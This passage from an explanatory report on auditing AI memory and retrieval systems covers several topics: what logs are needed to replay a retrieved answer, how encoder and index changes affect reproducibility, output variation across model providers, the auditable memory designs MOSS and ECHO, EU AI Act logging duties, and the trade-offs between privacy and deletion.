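Among the 20 open models in the Minecraft test, larger ones gave more accurate answers (a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match) but were no better at abstaining when they didn't know. Abstention also didn't improve with release date across all 27 models. Developers' choices seem to matter more than size or age. With one search, GPT-5 mini abstained on 70.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 33.0% for the older GPT-4.1 mini, while Qwen3-Next, which is also newer than GPT-4.1 mini, abstained on only 13.0%. The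 study didn't include the largest commercial models.

Stronger models had no consistent advantage with outdated documents. When told to follow the document, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers and Llama-3.1-8B lost 66%. In software, the larger model lost 17% and the smaller one 29%. Ahmed and colleagues found no systematic effect of size, and GPT-5.5's medical result suggests that knowing the right answer gives a model little protection. Stronger models may lack an advantage because they also understand false or outdated documents better.

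Model size made the clearest difference when the prompt gave the date the old guidance stopped applying. The larger models then almost always switched to the current answer, giving the old answer 100 and 94 percentage points less often after that date than before it. The drop was only 18 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 30 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

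## What must a system record so that its use of memory can be audited?

Suppose a museum's assistant told a visitor in March that the museum closes at 8 pm on Fridays, and the visitor found it shut at 7 pm. In June an auditor asks the same question and gets the right answer, 6 pm, because staff corrected the entry in April. To find the error, the auditor has to replay the March answer by running the same search on the bank as it was in March and giving the model the same input.

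According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record of each answer must include the prompt, retrieved text, prompt template, model configuration and encoder version. A full replay needs a few more items.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Version of the bank | The search runs on corrected entries and misses the one that caused the error |
| Version of the encoder | The same question and entries get different embeddings, so the ranking changes |
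| The query | Many systems rewrite a question before searching, so the user's own words may return other entries |
| Candidates and their scores | The auditor can't tell whether the right hours were missing from the bank or came sixth when k was 5 |
| k, filters and search settings | The replay returns entries that the model never received, or leaves some out |
| The exact input | An entry that the system retrieved but cut to save space looks as if the model had read it |
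| Model version and settings | A newer model may ignore the wrong entry |
| The answer | The auditor has only the visitor's recollection to compare with |

With latent memory, the exact input includes the vectors that the model received.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research tool that records most of this for AI agents. It saves the complete input before each model call and tracks each memory from its selection to any later change. The agent has no access to the logging tool.

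### Replaying the search

Adding entries to a memory bank can change what a search returns, even if nobody has edited the existing entries. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) indexed about 7,920 documents, recorded the top 50 for each of 100 questions, added about 1,980 more documents and searched again. On average, about 80% of the original results remained. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged bank, so exact search would probably also have replaced about a fifth of the results. The remaining documents kept their order, which means the others were missing because new documents had displaced them.

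Changing the encoder made a bigger difference. Wang, Tallent and colleagues ran exact searches with three encoders on the same 5,000 documents, and any two encoders shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. An operator who re-embeds a bank with a different encoder may therefore be unable to reproduce about half of the old results, even if the text hasn't changed. The three encoders came from different developers, so upgrading from one version of an encoder to the next might change less.

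Lyu and colleagues warned that two builds of an approximate search index from the same data may return different passages. Wang, Tallent and colleagues got identical results in five runs with every index type they tried, but they had fixed the documents, the embeddings and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Without such controls, builds do vary. *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (2024) reports that a compressed HNSW index scored 4% below exact search on biomedical questions, averaged over five trials, with a largest gap of 5.8%.

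The order in which entries go into an HNSW index can also affect which ones a search returns. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling this order raised accuracy on one dataset by 3.7 points at the fastest search setting and by 0.8 points at the most thorough one. On another dataset it made almost no difference. An operator could record the seed, the order and the software version, but keeping a copy of the index file is simpler.

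If the log contains the retrieved entries, an auditor can see what the model received without repeating the search. Repeating it is still useful for checking that the log is accurate, or for testing whether a larger k would have included the right hours.

### Replaying the answer

A commercial model may give different answers to exactly the same input. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) had models judge whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement. Each answer included a label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent the same 70 requests five times a day, on two days, to seven commercial models, each through two providers' services. All 14 combinations of model and service gave varying answers to at least one request, and in 12 the label itself changed.

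The table shows how many of the 70 requests gave differing results within one day, for some of the models.

| Model and service | Label changed | Cited passages changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI API | 14 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, on Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 |

In one case, two runs of Opus 5.5 cited different studies from the same document and assigned opposite labels. Shorter inputs of six retrieved chunks helped only a few models, and nine of the 14 combinations still varied on at least 48 of 49 such requests.

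Much of this variation can come from how a server runs the model. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the make-up of the batch affects tiny rounding errors, which can change a word and then everything after it. Suzuki tested this with Gemma by sending many requests at once. Without software that removes the effect of batching, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests. With it, all 350 outputs were identical to those from requests sent one at a time, but the run took 18% longer.

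Suzuki then built a complete retrieval pipeline with such controls at every stage. It processed 337 documents and produced 776 assessments, and every intermediate result was identical when Suzuki repeated the run on other days, in another order or on another machine with the same type of GPU. Outputs did change with a different type of GPU or different scheduling settings, so the system should record those too. Suzuki works for the company that built the pipeline, and the study measured repeatability, not accuracy, so identical results could still be wrong.

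The variation also affects tests of influence, in which an auditor removes an entry and reruns the model. Two runs of the same request to Opus 5.5 gave different labels about 8% of the time, averaged over all the requests. A single label change after a removal could therefore be chance, so the auditor has to run the model several times both with and without the entry.

The log should include the service and the date as well as the model's name, because the name alone doesn't identify the system that answered. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave stable labels within each day, but one or two labels differed between days although its identifier hadn't changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its output on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service and on 2 through Amazon's. TRACE saves both the name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, though neither would reveal a change made under the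 same name.

### How far practice falls short

The standard retrieval pipeline keeps none of these records by itself. *ContextNest* (2026) notes that the pipeline has no mechanism for tracking which version of a document informed an answer, and operators have to add one.

Research on memory has mostly neglected auditing. In their June 2026 survey of persistent agent memory, Ding and colleagues found that 269 of 435 works deal with retrieval and 88 with auditing, and they call the auditing work "shallow where it exists". Only 27 offer a way to undo decisions based on a bad entry. Most of their searches deliberately looked for work on governance, so the search method probably doesn't explain the imbalance. The imbalance is shrinking, as the share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or undoing rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

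In their survey of evidence tracing from the same month, Wang and colleagues rated seven well-known memory systems. All seven at least partly supported tracing what they write and retrieve. Three could partly detect outdated entries, and none had a working way to handle entries that conflict. Such a system might log that it retrieved two closing times for the museum without detecting that they disagree. Wang and colleagues did the ratings themselves, without an independent second rater.

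Commercial services log more than the basic pipeline does. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Amazon's and Google's retrieval services return sources with their answers. But none of the four vendors it examined offers cryptographic proof of what the bank contained. After the visitor's complaint, the museum could change both the March entry and the log, and the auditor would have no way to tell.

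A hash, a short code computed from a text, can expose such changes because changing even one letter gives a different code. If each line of a log includes the hash of the line before it, nobody can alter an old line undetected without recomputing all the later ones. Suzuki's pipeline stores its results in such a chain. The operator could still recompute the whole chain, so an outsider should keep a copy of the latest hash.

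### MOSS and ECHO

Two systems from 2026 were designed with auditing as a goal. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) replaces similarity search with database queries. The agent decides what to look for, such as conversations from last spring about a certain grant, and a program turns this into SQL, a language for requesting database rows that meet stated conditions. An auditor can read those conditions and rerun the query, whereas a similarity score of 0.82 doesn't show why a record matched.

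MOSS keeps the source files as plain text and logs every call. One scholar has used it daily since May 2025, and it holds 110,183 segments of that person's conversations. Lacasse and colleagues had not tested it on any benchmark by July 2026, so nobody knows how its answers compare with those of ordinary retrieval.

In MOSS, only the execution of a query is repeatable. Lacasse and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may write a different query the next time. New conversations also enter the database within seconds, so a replay needs a copy of the database from the time of the answer. The agent answers most questions from model-written summaries, without opening the source files. If a summary omits Sam's shellfish allergy, MOSS can produce a wrong answer that is fully documented, although the auditor can find the omission by reading the original conversation.

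*ECHO* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity search only to find candidates. It stores every event unaltered, with its speaker, source and time. It separately stores the memories that a model derives from these events, each linked to its source. If several versions of a fact remain valid and disagree, the system must report the conflict or abstain, however similar one of them is to the question.

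ECHO also stores when each fact was true and when the system learned it. Suppose the museum shortened its Friday hours on 1 March but staff didn't enter the change until 10 April. With both dates, an auditor can see that the March answer was false but agreed with the bank at that time.

Qian and colleagues warn that a traceable answer can still be false. A model may misread an event, and ECHO will then link the mistaken memory to the right source. ECHO checks that a cited entry exists and that the model received it, but these checks don't show that the entry supports the claim.

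The evidence on the accuracy of ECHO, an auditable memory system, is weak. In the latest comparison it answered 56.3% of questions correctly, against 51.7% for Mem0, a widely used memory system. In an earlier test on 91 matched questions, ECHO got 41.8% right and Mem0 64.8%. Qian and colleagues state that the records of the latest comparison omit the number of questions, the exact judging model and the token limits, so outsiders can't repeat it.

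### Legal duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty falls mainly on the provider that builds the system, while the organisation that uses it must keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months. The article doesn't mention retrieved passages or similarity scores, so a system could log its events without keeping enough to replay an answer. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so operators need to check which date is in force.

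Other laws can make a record of retrieval necessary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of India's data protection act, under which a system may use retrieved personal data only for the purpose the person agreed to. Without a record of what the system retrieved and why, an operator can't show that the system kept to that purpose.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

Text logs take fairly little space. Ten passages of 256 tokens each take about 10 KB, so a service that gives a million answers a day would add about 3.7 TB a year if it logged every passage in full. Storing only entry numbers and scores would take about 44 GB a year, but the operator would then have to keep every old version of every entry. Soft tokens take far more space. At 16 vectors per passage, a million answers would fill about 1.3 TB a day, so an operator would do better to store each vector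 once and log its number.

A complete log makes privacy harder to protect, because it contains what people asked and what the system knew about them. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores only hashes of the prompts and responses by default, and the full text only on request. If someone later produces a text, an auditor can use the hash to check whether it is the one the model received, but can't recover the text from the hash if nobody kept it.

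Deletion conflicts with auditing. Suppose Sam asks the assistant to forget the shellfish allergy. Deleting the note isn't enough, because the allergy may also appear in summaries, embeddings and the logged input of every restaurant recommendation. Ding and colleagues found that systems often delete one copy and leave others, and that unalterable logs make complete deletion harder. They found no work that reconciles deletion with auditing. If the operator deletes every copy, an auditor can no longer check why the assistant recommended a seafood restaurant.

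A partial solution is to keep the text only in the bank and log the entry's number and hash. After the operator deletes the entry, the log would still show that the model had received entry 412, but not what it contained. A plain hash of something short, such as a phone number, isn't safe, because anyone can try all possible numbers until one matches. The operator should mix a secret value into each hash and delete that value along with the entry.

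Operators also have to decide how long to keep the logs. Qian and colleagues warn against using auditability as a reason to store sensitive material indefinitely, but some fields require long retention. Medical device records, for example, must be kept for at least ten years. By then the provider may have withdrawn the model, leaving an auditor with only the logged input and answer.
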